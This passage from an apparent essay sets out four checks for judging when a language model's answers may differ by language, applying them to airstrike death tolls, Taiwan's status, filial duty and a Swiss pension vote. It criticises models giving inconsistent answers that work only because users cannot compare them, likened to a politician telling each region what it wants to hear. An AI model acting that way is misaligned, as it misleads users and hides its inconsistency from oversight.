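1. Does the difference match a difference between the speakers' own views?
2. Where did it come from?
3. Does it persist when the user's situation is stated?
4. Could the model show both answers to the user and defend them?

The first check needs a survey and matters only where people's views bear on the right answer. The second looks for causes that would discredit a difference, such as censorship, mistranslation or chance. The third shows whether the model used the language only as a clue to the user's circumstances. The fourth finds differences that work only because users can't see them. A fluent model can defend almost anything, so people from both language communities should judge its defenses.

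GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for airstrikes when asked in the attackers' language. The first check doesn't apply here, because an airstrike killed the same number of people whatever Turkish or Kurdish speakers believe. The difference probably comes from confusion with other attacks and gaps in the training text, which don't justify it, and stating where the user lives wouldn't justify it either. Showing both numbers wouldn't make them both correct. A range with sources would be defensible, and the model should then give it in both languages.

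**Taiwan's status.** "Is Taiwan a country?" combines several kinds of question. The facts are that Taiwan has its own elected government, that the People's Republic has never governed it, and that only about a dozen states formally recognize it. Whether this makes it a country depends on how "country" is defined, and whether it should be independent is a question of policy and morality.

The first check gives no clear result, because people in Beijing and Taipei both write Chinese and often hold opposite views on Taiwan. On the second, Ko's test suggests that the developer's country affects the answer much more than the language does. Government rules on what a model may say are no reason to defer to its answer. The third check changes little, because where a user lives doesn't change the facts about Taiwan. Suppose a model calls Taiwan a province of China in Chinese and a self-governing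 democracy in English. If one person saw both answers, the model would almost certainly have to explain what each leaves out. It could defend a single answer that states the facts, explains that the dispute is partly over what makes a country, and attributes each position to those who hold it.

**A duty to aging parents** is the best candidate for a legitimate difference, though part of the question is legal. Chinese law requires adult children to support parents who can't support themselves. So does the law of Ontario, where most people speak English, but England has no such general duty. A model that assumed a legal duty in Chinese and none in English would mislead many English speakers in Toronto.

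For the moral part, a survey might well find that Chinese and English speakers differ, but researchers haven't clearly shown that models' moral answers follow such differences. A shift that comes from ordinary people's writing about their families deserves more respect than one that comes from the model understanding the question less well in one language. Stating the parents' circumstances should remove most of the difference, and a realist will usually object to whatever remains. The model can pass the fourth check by giving the reasons for both views in either language.

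Suppose a voter in Fribourg, a bilingual Swiss canton, asks a model in German and then in French how to vote in a referendum on pension reform. Barmettler found no sign that models' votes follow the divide between German- and French-speaking Swiss, and some of the differences between languages look like quirks in how a model handles a language. The voter's canton, pension and ballot are the same in both conversations, so stating them should remove any difference.

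A model that recommended a no vote in German and a yes vote in French would resemble a politician who tells voters in each region what they want to hear. The model could tell a voter how each region leans, but it could report the same fact in both languages. If she says that she cares most about keeping pensions affordable for younger workers, the model can explain which vote fits that priority, and its answer should be the same in German and French.
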